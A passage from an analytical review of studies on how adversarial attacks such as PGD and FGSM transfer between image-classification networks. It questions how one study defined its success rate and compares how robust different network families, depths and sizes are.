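| RegNet_X_1_6GF | 83.26% | 9.2 | 77.0% |
| ResNet50 | 83.33% | 25.6 | 76.1% |
| DenseNet169 | 85.03% | 14.1 | 75.6% |
| DenseNet201 | 85.18% | 20.0 | 76.9% |
| ResNet101 | 85.87% | 44.5 | 77.4% |
| ResNet152 | 86.70% | 60.2 | 78.3% |
| RegNet_X_32GF | 87.26% | 107.8 | 80.6% |

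RegNet_X_32GF had the highest rate under all 14 settings, and AlexNet had the lowest under eight. Among the ResNets, the mean rate rises with every increase in depth, from 79.08% at 18 layers to 86.70% at 152. It also rises with size among the DenseNets and RegNets, and among the VGG networks if those with and without batch normalisation are taken separately.

AlexNet was the best source of transferred attacks in eight settings, and RegNet_X_32GF was the worst in eight. Klause and Bunzel conclude that an attack is more likely to transfer from a simple or small network, and more likely to succeed against a complex or large one. They see this as consistent with the findings of Demontis and colleagues. The one outlier they name is VGG11, which they consider fairly simple but which was the worst source for targeted PGD and FGSM.

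### Few layers and low accuracy, but not few parameters

Klause and Bunzel use "simple", "small", "complex" and "large" without saying how they measure them. A rank correlation can help show which meaning fits. It compares two orderings of the same networks, and is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The study doesn't include the following correlations, which compare its 20 means with PyTorch's figures and, for depth, with the standard layer counts of AlexNet, the VGGs, the ResNets and the DenseNets.

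| Property of the target | Networks | Rank correlation with mean reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | all 20 | 0.92 |
| Number of layers | 14 | 0.93 |
| Computation per picture | all 20 | 0.22 |
| Parameters | all 20 | −0.17 |
| Parameters, without AlexNet and the VGGs | 13 | 0.93 |

Parameter count barely predicts robustness across the whole set. VGG19 has 18 times as many parameters as DenseNet121, yet its mean is five points lower.

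As the last row shows, the relationship breaks down for AlexNet and the VGG networks, whose three final fully connected layers hold roughly nine-tenths of their parameters. The newer designs have much smaller final layers. Among the 13 networks without such large final layers, parameter count follows the reported rate about as well as clean accuracy does. The full set does not support the claim that smaller networks are safer, because its six largest networks are all among the nine with the lowest rates.

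Depth and clean accuracy both fit well, but the data can't separate them. For the 14 networks with a standard layer count, the correlation with clean accuracy is also 0.92. The deeper networks here are nearly always more accurate, and mostly more recent. The 20 networks also belong to only seven families, so they are far from independent.

A few pairs of networks have roughly equal accuracy. DenseNet121 and VGG19_BN both classify about 74% of unaltered pictures correctly, but their reported attack success rates are 82.74% and 78.46%. ResNet18 and VGG11 are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy and three points apart in reported attack success. The VGG networks therefore have lower reported attack success rates than their accuracy alone would suggest, possibly because of their plain design, their depth or some other trait of the family.

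PyTorch also offers newer weights for some of these networks, trained with a better recipe, and the study doesn't specify which set it used. The choice matters little for the ranking, since the correlation is 0.91 with the newer accuracies for the three larger ResNets and the RegNets.

### What the success rate counts

The 0.92 correlation between the "success" rate and clean accuracy suggests that the measure needs a second look. If "success" meant all of the target's errors divided by all pictures, less accurate networks should tend to have higher rates, but the two least accurate have the lowest. The pattern would be expected if the rate were instead the share of pictures classified correctly, because accurate networks classify more pictures correctly with or without an attack.

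Klause and Bunzel don't give a formula or denominator for their success rate, state the attack budget, or name the set of pictures they attacked. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a function that computes success from clean pictures, adversarial pictures and labels, but they don't mention using it. Read literally, a success rate of 92% means that the target misclassified 92 of every 100 adversarial pictures. It could also mean that the target still classified 92 correctly and the attack fooled it on at most eight.

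The rates for the separate attacks are relevant to the choice of reading. The last two columns show 100 minus each reported figure, which is the share misclassified under the second reading.

| Attack | Reported, untargeted | Reported, targeted | 100 minus untargeted | 100 minus targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% | 75% | 54% | 25% |
| FGSM | 64% | 83% | 36% | 17% |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89% | 89% | 11% | 11% |
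| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 92% | 93% | 8% | 7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 93% | 93% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepFool | 92% | – | 8% | – |
| Spatial Transformation | 94% | – | 6% | – |
| Square Attack | – | 94% | – | 6% |
| Boundary Attack | – | 94% | – | 6% |

Taken literally, the reported figures are very strange. DeepFool's examples, which should transfer poorly, fool other networks 92% of the time, twice as often as untargeted PGD's. Su and colleagues found that untargeted examples from FGSM and iterative FGSM transferred far better than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

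Targeted attacks also beat untargeted ones in the reported figures, by 29 points for PGD and 19 for FGSM. This would be surprising even if any wrong label counted as a success, and much more surprising if the target network had to return the attacker's chosen label. Even in Su and colleagues' white-box tests, targeted FGSM produced the chosen label less than 3% of the time.

Subtracting the figures from 100 removes most of these oddities. PGD and FGSM become the strongest attacks, the minimum-distance attacks become weak, and untargeted PGD and FGSM beat their targeted versions. VGG11 goes from the worst source for targeted PGD and FGSM to the best, which agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that VGG networks are unusually good sources. One remaining difference from their results is that PGD would transfer better than FGSM, at 54% against 36%, whereas they found FGSM at least as good as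 its iterative version.

The white-box results don't fit either reading of the success rate. Klause and Bunzel report a mean of about 87%, almost identical for every attack, and the averages for targeted and untargeted attacks differ only in the fourth decimal place. If 87% is the share of images that fooled the network, DeepFool worked better on other networks (92%) than on the one whose boundary it was designed to cross. If 87% is the share still classified correctly, white-box attacks did very little damage, and PGD did much more after transfer. Since the figure hardly changes with the attack, it seems more likely to reflect the networks or the images. The white-box and transfer tables may also use different definitions.

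Other numbers in the study don't agree with each other on any reading:

- The text gives the rates for untargeted PGD as running from 75% on AlexNet to 92% on RegNet_X_32GF. The table of attacks gives a mean of 46%, which is impossible if the lowest value is 75%. The targeted mean, 75%, doesn't fit either, since it would equal the minimum.
- The 14 attack means average 85.1%, and the 20 target means average 79.9%. Both should summarise the same 5,320 results, and rounding can't explain a gap of five points.

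Under the second reading, the targets still classified 92% to 94% of the pictures correctly after the attack. That is higher than the ImageNet accuracy of any network in the study, so the pictures would have to be an easier set. They could be easier if the experiment left out pictures that the source misclassified before the attack, as Su and colleagues did.

With such a filter, networks could score differently even if an attack did nothing. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, mostly easy ones, and RegNet_X_32GF would get nearly all of those right too. RegNet_X_32GF gets 80.6% right, and AlexNet could be correct on at most 70% of those (56.5 divided by 80.6). If "success" counted correct answers, AlexNet would therefore look like an excellent source and a very resistant target. The study reports both findings for AlexNet. However, this explanation can't be complete, because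 the reported standard deviation between networks for the minimum-distance attacks, 3%, is too small for gaps of that size.

If the figures do count correct answers, the conclusion about targets reverses. SqueezeNet would have the highest average error rate, 32%, followed by AlexNet with 29%, and RegNet_X_32GF would have the lowest, 13%. AlexNet would also go from the best source to the worst under eight settings. Even then, the figures wouldn't prove that complex networks resist attacks better, because SqueezeNet and AlexNet might make some of the same errors on unaltered pictures.

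The order of the attacks makes the second reading more likely than the first, but this is an inference from published averages. The raw predictions for a single pair of networks would probably settle the question. The conference version that followed in November, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), repeats in its abstract that complex networks were more vulnerable. There appears to be no published correction. Until someone establishes what the rate counts, the ranking of the 20 targets can't be used as evidence for or against simple designs.

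### Similarity between networks as a predictor

Klause and Bunzel mainly wanted to know whether the similarity between two networks predicts how well attacks transfer between them, and the ranking of targets was a by-product. If similarity does predict transfer, a designer could estimate a new network's vulnerability by comparing it with existing ones.

They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two networks respond to the same pictures. Take one layer from each network and show both networks n pictures. For the first layer, build a table K with n rows and n columns, in which each entry records how similar the layer's responses to two of the pictures are. Build a second table, L, for the other layer in the same way. The two layers may have quite different numbers of units, but both tables are n by n, so they are directly comparable. After centring,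 which removes the row and column averages, the score is

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if both layers group the pictures in the same way, and 0 if their groupings are unrelated. Unlike the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues used, CKA does not involve the direction in which a change to the picture raises the loss. Two networks can group ordinary pictures alike and still have different weak points.

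Klause and Bunzel averaged the scores over all pairs of layers to get one score per pair of networks. These scores varied little, with a mean of 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a range from 0.32 to 0.57. SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5 were the most alike, and VGG11_BN and DenseNet201 were the least alike. Early layers tended to be similar across designs, while middle layers differed more. The average mixes useful comparisons with rather meaningless ones, such as the first layer of one network against the last layer of another.

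For this reason they added a second score, Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages only over layers at about the same relative depth. It ranges more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, and is clearly higher for pairs of networks from the same family, but it didn't predict transfer any better than the first score.

Klause and Bunzel tested the link by correlating similarity with the reported success rate across the targets, separately for each source and attack, using four kinds of correlation. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed some relationship as sources, and the ResNets and RegNets showed none. No attack had a consistent correlation across all sources. The study used absolute values, so it would count a link whether similar networks had higher or lower success rates. Some of the strongest correlations came from PGD and FGSM attacks computed on AlexNet, but their success rates differed by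 only seven percentage points between targets. Klause and Bunzel attribute these correlations to the small differences in the data.

*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) used a different measure of feature similarity and found that greater similarity generally went with greater attack success. The weak result for CKA may therefore be due more to the score itself, or to the unclear success rate, than to a weak link between similarity and attack success.

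### The decision tree and its 90% accuracy

More optimistically, the study's abstract reports that a decision tree predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for black-box attacks and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The tree's inputs were the similarity score for a pair of networks and the number of layers in each. Klause and Bunzel trained it on a random 80% of the results and tested it on the other 20%. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the reported rate.

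| Attacks in the subset | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 96% | 74% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 91% | 71% |
| All except PGD and FGSM | 35% | 33% |
| Single-step | 28% | 3% |
| All | 8% | 4% |
| White-box | 3% | 4% |

Only the targeted versions of the first two groups pass 90%. For white-box methods (here, those that need full access to the source), the tree had a higher mean squared error than a model that always predicts the average rate, by 15% for targeted attacks and 34% for untargeted ones.

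Klause and Bunzel couldn't explain why two groups did so well. They inspected the tree and plotted the similarity scores against the success rates, but saw no pattern. SqueezeNet, for example, is most similar to MNASNet, but that pair had one of the lowest success rates.

One reason may be that the tree's inputs don't include the attack. If a subset mixes several attacks, the tree has to make the same prediction for all of them on a given pair of networks. That is harmless for Square and Boundary Attack, which both average 94%, and for the targeted Carlini and Wagner attacks, which both average 93%, but it makes accurate prediction impossible for a group that contains both untargeted PGD, at 46%, and DeepFool, at 92%. Even in the group without PGD and FGSM, the averages range from 89% to 94%, which is too wide for a tolerance of one point.

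The layer counts are a bigger problem. Most of the 20 networks have a distinctive number of layers, so the count may identify the network. A tree could learn that a target with AlexNet's layer count has a low transfer rate without using the similarity score. The study doesn't report how well layer counts alone predict transfer.

Such memorising would raise test accuracy under the random split, because nearly every network in the test set also appears in the training set. The published accuracies are consistent with a split by individual result. For example, 73.68% is 56 out of 76, which is a fifth of the 380 pairs for one attack, and 91.45% is 139 out of 152, which is a fifth of the 760 results for two attacks. In a subset with two attacks, about 80% of the test results would have a near-duplicate in the training data, with the same source and target but the other attack.

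A designer with a new network needs predictions for a target that was not in the tree's training data. One could test whether the tree can make them by removing every result that involves one network, training on the rest, and predicting the removed results, then repeating this for each of the 20 networks. A tree that had only memorised its targets would do badly on this test.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) nevertheless cites the study as having shown that CKA is effective for estimating black-box success rates, a much stronger claim than the study's own findings support. It proposes that organisations test a network against attacks from at least one similar and one dissimilar source, with suggested CKA thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. Testing with varied sources is sensible whether or not CKA predicts transfer. But CKA among the 20 networks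 had a mean of 0.45, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.57, so many targets may have no source that counts as similar.

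## Comparisons of convolutional networks by family, depth and size

Several other studies have tested adversarial examples made for one convolutional network on another. Most define their success rate, which makes their results for each target network easier to interpret than those of Klause and Bunzel. In these studies, neither a plain design nor a low parameter count reliably protects a network. On ImageNet, the deeper members of a family usually resist transferred attacks better than the shallower ones.

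The safest way to compare two targets is to attack both from the same source. If attacks computed on network A fool network B more often than attacks computed on B fool A, B may be the weaker target or A may be the better source. Attacking both from a third network removes this ambiguity, although the third network may still resemble one of them more than the other.

### VGG networks as sources and as targets

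The 18 networks that Su and colleagues tested in 2018 came from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet and NASNet. Inception blocks run filters of several sizes side by side, MobileNets are small networks for phones, and NASNet was designed by an automated search. The attacks included EAD-L1, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

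Among untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by iterative FGSM, EAD-L1 and Carlini and Wagner's attack. FGSM transferred better with a larger perturbation limit, and iterative FGSM with fewer steps. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that iterative FGSM transferred better than FGSM between most pairs of networks. FGSM did better only when the source was a VGG network and the target was a ResNet or DenseNet.

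For every attack that Su and colleagues tested, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources of transferable adversarial examples. They suggest that the reason is the networks' simple convolutional design, from which the other networks descend. The design is simple in structure, although these two networks have more parameters than any of the other 16. Transfer was also asymmetric. Iterative FGSM examples from VGG-16 fooled Inception-v2 very often, but those from Inception-v2 fooled VGG-16 much less often. This could mean that VGG-16 is the more resistant target, or only that it is the stronger source. They discuss their transfer results mainly by source and don't rank the targets.

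Wu, Zhu and colleagues found an asymmetry in the other direction, with the VGG network as the weaker source and the more vulnerable target. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks classified correctly and a perturbation budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. Iterative FGSM examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of pictures, while those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%.

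Two differences between the studies might explain this. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used VGG networks with batch normalisation, whereas Su and colleagues used the original versions without it. Neither study varied batch normalisation alone. The perturbation budgets also differed widely. Su and colleagues' main matrix for iterative FGSM allowed changes of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 77 out of 255. But their VGG networks remained strong sources of transferred attacks at 0.1, so the budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

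Wu, Zhu and colleagues point out that the similarity between two networks' decision boundaries is the same in both directions. Similarity alone therefore can't explain why attacks have a success rate of 58.7% in one direction and 15.9% in the other.

Both studies found that attacks transfer best within a family. In Su and colleagues' matrix for iterative FGSM, transfer between networks of different depths within the VGG, ResNet or DenseNet family was close to 100%, and transfer outside the family was often much lower. Su and colleagues suggest that an attacker could identify the design of an unknown network by seeing which family's examples fool it. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests, VGG-13 and VGG-16 fooled each other on more than 90% of pictures, while no other source fooled either of them on more than 58.7% (DenseNet-121 against VGG-13). A target's column mean can therefore be high just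 because the matrix includes several networks from its family.

### The white-box link between accuracy and robustness

Su and colleagues' best-known result concerns white-box attacks. For each network, they searched for the smallest budget at which iterative FGSM produced a randomly chosen wrong label. This budget tended to be smaller for more accurate networks. For six of the networks, they fitted the line

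d = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − a)

where a is the network's clean accuracy as a fraction and d is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1. AlexNet's accuracy of 56.9% gives 0.038, or about 10 out of 255. NASNet's accuracy of 82.7% gives 0.011, or about 3. Halving the error rate lowers d by 0.02.

AlexNet was the most robust network in these tests and one of the simplest by number of layers. The fitted line describes only networks with the best available trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On that line, a network with 59.1% accuracy would have a distortion of 0.036, almost the same as AlexNet's. However, one MobileNet with that accuracy and about 1.4 million parameters was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, so neither low accuracy nor small size accounts for its robustness.

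These figures don't rank the networks by their vulnerability to transferred attacks, because a network that is weak against white-box attacks can still be strong against most transferred ones. The high-complexity ridge classifier showed this pattern in Demontis and colleagues' malware tests.

### ResNets against VGG networks

*TREND*, the 2020 study of transfer and ensemble design, concluded that ResNets are easier targets than VGG networks and that defenders should avoid ResNets. Its main evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The networks included ResNets with 18, 34 and 101 layers, and VGG networks with 11 and 19 layers, each with and without batch normalisation. The attacks were PGD with a budget of 8/255 and Carlini and Wagner's attack with a higher confidence setting. The results are averages over five training runs from different random starting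 points.

Adversarial examples made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than examples made on ResNets fooled VGG networks. This comparison excludes attacks within a family, but it swaps both source and target, so the difference could arise because VGG networks produce more transferable examples, because ResNets are easier to fool, or both.

The scoring rule may also have widened the gap. *TREND* used pictures that both networks originally classified correctly, and divided the number that transferred by the number that had fooled the source. In its separate tests of random starting points, PGD fooled VGG-11 without batch normalisation on an average of 7,039 pictures, while DeepFool fooled the same kind of network on 8,117, with smaller changes. The rule excludes the pictures on which PGD failed, which makes VGG-11 look like a better source and raises the scores in the ResNet columns.

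On ImageNet the pattern held only partly. ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-19 had some of the highest column means. *TREND* attributes the high VGG means to attacks transferring well between the two VGG networks. The ResNet means may be high for the same reason, since the sources also included related networks. The average over five starting points probably applies only to the CIFAR networks, because the ImageNet accuracies have no spread between runs and match those of PyTorch's pretrained networks to the second decimal place.

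### Skip connections in the source and in the target

*TREND* links the weakness of ResNets to their skip connections, or shortcuts. It cites *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), but that paper studies attacks computed on ResNets rather than attacks against them.

A block with a skip connection adds its input z to the output of its layers, f(z). The derivative of z + f(z) is 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip connection and f′ from the layers. Over two blocks, the gradient contains the product

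(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′

Each term represents a path back through the network, and the last term's path goes through the layers of both blocks. The paper's attack, the Skip Gradient Method, multiplies every f′ by a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the terms become 1, 0.5f₁′, 0.5f₂′ and 0.25f₂′f₁′. This scales down paths through more layers by a larger factor, so the attack relies more on the skip connections.

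The change made attacks transfer much better. Ordinary PGD examples from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 26.6% of pictures, compared with 44.8% for the new method. When the source was DenseNet-201, which has about 30 times as many skip connections, the rate rose from 36.0% to 65.5%. The target was always Inception-v3, and for each source the attacker changed only how they computed the gradient. The experiment therefore shows that skip connections can make a network a better source, but it did not test whether they make a network a weaker target.

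The paper's other results do allow a comparison of targets with and without skip connections. The following rates are for ordinary PGD with a budget of 16 out of 255, on pictures that all the source networks classified correctly:

| Target | Skip connections | Fooled by ResNet-152 examples | Fooled by DenseNet-201 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, batch normalisation | no | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| SENet-154 | yes | 29.4% | 39.8% |
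| Inception-v3 | no | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| Inception-v4 | no | 21.0% | 31.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 19.1% | 25.9% |

VGG-19 has the plainest design in the table and was the easiest to fool. Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are the most closely matched pair, with similar blocks and clean accuracies of 80.2% and 80.4%. Inception-ResNet-v2, which has skip connections, was slightly more resistant to attacks from both source models, even though both sources also have skip connections. One pair can't prove that skip connections protect a target, but these columns give no evidence that they make it more vulnerable.

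*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, also studies source networks and extends the method to those without skip connections. Inception-v3 has none, but its parallel branches contain different numbers of layers, so an attacker can again favour the shorter paths.

### Why a later study found VGG the weakest

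*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* contradicts *TREND* on which family is more vulnerable to transferred attacks. It tested AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and VGG-11 was the easiest to fool with attacks from the other two. Each comparison uses the same source for both targets, so the result can't be due to one source producing stronger attacks than another.

The two studies differ in almost every other respect:

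| | *TREND* | *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Web photographs in three two-class tasks, such as cats and dogs |
| Training | From random weights on CIFAR | Fine-tuning of existing networks |
| VGG versions | 11 and 19 layers, with and without batch normalisation on CIFAR | 11 layers, with batch normalisation |
| Main attacks compared | PGD at 8/255; Carlini and Wagner | Translation-invariant FGSM, with a tuned budget |
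| Denominator | Pictures that fooled the source | All adversarial pictures made from ones the source first classified correctly |

Translation-invariant FGSM, which was designed to transfer, looks for changes that still work when the picture shifts slightly. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* tried perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 and chose the most successful one that kept the pictures above a fairly loose similarity threshold. These changes could be much larger than those in *TREND*. Its fine-tuned networks also started from weights learned on another task, probably ImageNet, so they may have kept features that *TREND*'s CIFAR networks never learned.

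No experiment changes these conditions one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. Tests by Wu, Zhu and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is treating all ResNets as one kind of target. Their iterative FGSM examples from DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-18 on 63.8% of images, VGG-13 on 58.7%, VGG-16 on 57.8% and ResNet-101 on 50.7%. The VGG networks fell between the two ResNets, so whether ResNets looked weaker or stronger than VGGs in these tests depended on which ResNet was the target.

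The two studies also test different meanings of "simple". *TREND* compares a plain design with one that has skip connections. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* measures complexity by the number of parameters. Its AlexNet has 61 million, its ResNet 11 million and its VGG 132 million. VGG, the most complex target by this measure, was also the weakest, as the claim for simple networks implies. But if complexity is measured by depth, the results for attacks from AlexNet contradict that claim, because VGG-11 has fewer layers than ResNet-18.

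### Parameter counts and initial weights

Ben Daya, Shafiee and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested size more directly in *On Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, whose newest references date from 2018. They attacked 18 networks trained on MNIST and 11 trained on CIFAR-10, using FGSM, iterative FGSM and an attack that alters a single pixel. For each dataset, they used 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. They measured complexity by the number of parameters and the number of multiply-and-add operations needed to classify an image.

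They concluded that neither number indicates how robust a network is or how well attacks transfer. On CIFAR-10, the two networks most robust to FGSM and iterative FGSM were Network in Network, with 6.55 million parameters, and SqueezeNet, with 0.73 million. The most vulnerable was LeNet-5, an early design with 0.09 million. However, the examples in the study's discussion of complexity all come from direct attacks on the network being tested, not transferred ones, so the evidence on transfer is weaker than the conclusion suggests.

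The same study found that initial weights affect transfer. Training starts from random weights, and several standard initialization methods determine how widely they are spread. Under FGSM, networks with Gaussian initialization generally had higher transfer rates than those with Xavier initialization. The choice made little difference to most white-box results.

*TREND* found almost no effect of initial weights when it trained ten copies of each network from different random seeds. Among copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 89.9% of PGD examples transferred, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Ben Daya and colleagues instead changed the initialization method, which can affect how well a network learns. AlexNet reached 93.9% accuracy on MNIST with Gaussian initialization and about 99.4% with the other two methods. The effect they found on transfer may therefore come from the quality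 of the trained network rather than from the starting weights.

Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024), in *From Attack to Defense*, found that middle-sized networks were the most robust on ImageNet, but their main comparison used query attacks rather than transferred ones. In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered pictures to the target and uses its answers to improve the next attempt, so no source network is needed. They measured robustness by how much a picture had to change before the target misclassified it, on a scale that starts at 0 for no visible difference in structure.

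The HopSkipJump attack needed average changes of 0.081 and 0.083 to fool the middle-sized networks GoogLeNet (an early Inception network) and Xception. It needed 0.024 for the much larger VGG-19 and 0.015 for the very small ShuffleNet V2. The variation between pictures was about as large as the averages. The grouping by size is also questionable, because the "heavy-weight" group includes a DenseNet listed with fewer parameters than two of the three "middle-weight" networks. On the CIFAR datasets, the lightest networks needed the largest changes under two of the three attacks, so the advantage of a middle size depends on the dataset even for query attacks.

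### AlexNet and LeNet as targets

AlexNet and LeNet are early networks that are simple in several ways, with few layers and no shortcuts. In these comparisons, the strongest evidence that simple targets resist transferred attacks comes from Wu, Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, which used FGSM with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255. Examples from ResNet-20 fooled LeNet 25.4% of the time and a DenseNet 71.6% of the time. Examples from the DenseNet fooled LeNet 26.0% of the time and ResNet-20 72.0% of the time. LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of unaltered pictures, so if the rates include those pictures, the attacks had almost no effect on it.

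Adversarial examples computed on LeNet also transferred poorly, fooling ResNet-20 and the DenseNet only about 29% of the time. Those two networks both have skip connections and high accuracy, and LeNet has neither. LeNet may therefore resist their attacks because it is unlike them, or because simpler networks are harder to fool. Testing LeNet against attacks computed on another small, plain network would help to distinguish these explanations.

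*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) attacked classifiers of aerial images and found that AlexNet had the highest average transfer success rate of any target, 79.32%. The study suggests that the relatively simple structures of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 may make them less robust, contrary to the claim that simple networks resist transfer. However, the attack adds imitation clouds rather than faint noise, so the result may not apply to attacks such as PGD.

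AlexNet also had no clear advantage in an earlier matrix, published in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). Attacks from the other four networks fooled it 54% of the time on average, compared with 45% for GoogLeNet and 39% for ResNet-152. The averages for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were 62% and 61%, or about 55% and 54% if attacks transferred between the two are excluded. ResNet-152, by far the deepest of the five, was the hardest to fool regardless of which other network the attacks came from.

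### What happens as depth grows within a family

Comparing networks of one family removes many of the differences in design. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet matrix contains two depths each of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. For each family, the following table averages the success of attacks from the four networks outside it:

| Targets, shallower and deeper | FGSM | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 | 41% and 25% | 43% and 32% |
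| VGG-13 and VGG-16, batch normalisation | 47% and 40% | 54% and 51% |
| DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 | 29% and 22% | 32% and 26% |

The rows aren't comparable because each has a different set of sources. Within rows, the deeper target had the lower fooling rate in all 24 comparisons (four sources, three families and two attacks). Some differences were tiny, such as 56.0% for VGG-13 and 55.9% for VGG-16 under iterative FGSM from DenseNet-161. The clearest difference was for FGSM from VGG-13, which fooled ResNet-18 on 35.5% of pictures and ResNet-101 on 14.8%.

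Under a stronger attack, the deeper ResNet was still harder to fool than the shallower one, but the deeper VGG network was not. Wu, Zhu and colleagues averaged the source's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the picture, which smooths out irregularities that the target may not share. Attacks from VGG-13 fooled ResNet-34 on 54.1% of pictures and ResNet-152 on 33.5%. Attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-19 slightly more often than VGG-13, at 84.3% against 82.2%, and attacks from ResNet-152 had a similar result. The two VGG networks differ by only six layers, which may be why depth made little difference.

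The pattern also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 was more resistant than ResNet-20 or ResNet-44 to attacks from the same source. On MNIST, depth had almost no effect. Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested fully connected networks with two, four and eight hidden layers of 500 neurons each, and these targets differed by less than two percentage points under FGSM attacks from any given source.

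Other comparisons agree with the ImageNet result, though less directly. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016), 12.13% of FGSM examples from ResNet-101 fooled ResNet-50, while 7.97% of those from ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-101. The deeper network may be harder to fool, or the examples made on it may transfer better. Su and colleagues found that a white-box attack that limits the largest change to any pixel needed slightly larger changes to fool deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks. Juraev and colleagues found that query attacks needed larger changes to fool deeper members of a family. Their fourth attack, which starts with transferred examples and improves them through queries, also succeeded less often against deeper networks.

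Depth may not be the cause, because the deeper networks in these ImageNet families are usually also more accurate. ResNet-18 classifies 69.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and ResNet-101 classifies 77.4%. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used only pictures that every network classified correctly, but a more accurate network may still favor the correct label by a wider margin on the same picture, so an attack has to raise the network's loss more.

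Newer benchmarks do little to settle this. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes only one network from each of its four convolutional families. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) has 16 targets but only eight designs, each trained in two ways, with standard training and on adversarial examples. Klause and Bunzel included several depths per family, and the success rates they report rise with depth among the ResNets. This contradicts the earlier ImageNet results if the rates measure errors, but agrees with them if the rates measure correct answers.

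## Shared features and similarity between source and target

LeNet may have resisted the attacks in Wu, Zhu and colleagues' tests because it is simple or because it is unlike the source networks. One theory connects these explanations by proposing that an attack transfers when source and target rely on the same patterns in a picture, and that these patterns predict the correct label but are easy to reverse with a small change. Vulnerability would then depend on what the two networks share as well as on the target itself. A simple network might resist because it never learned the patterns that the attack reverses.

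### Patterns that are predictive but brittle

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

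Here E is the average over pictures. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst change δ that the attacker's budget allows:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, or brittle. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.5. If an attacker can lower this average by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.3 or above and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, to −0.3, the feature is non-robust because it then points to the wrong class on average.

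Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even a brittle one. Two networks trained on similar images are therefore likely to learn some of the same brittle features, and an attack that reverses those features in one network will also mislead the other.

In the following invented example, three targets each add up evidence for the correct label, and a score below zero means an error. The attack reverses every brittle feature that the source uses and leaves all other features unchanged.

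| Target | Robust features | Brittle features shared with the source | Other brittle features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

B depends on brittle features as much as A does, but on different ones, so attacks from this source can't fool it, though attacks from another source might. C learned few brittle features of any kind, so attacks from any source can do it little harm. C also starts with a lower score, which would make it less accurate on difficult images. Gradient alignment measures a similar overlap between two networks, but only for one image at a time.

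### The test with relabelled pictures

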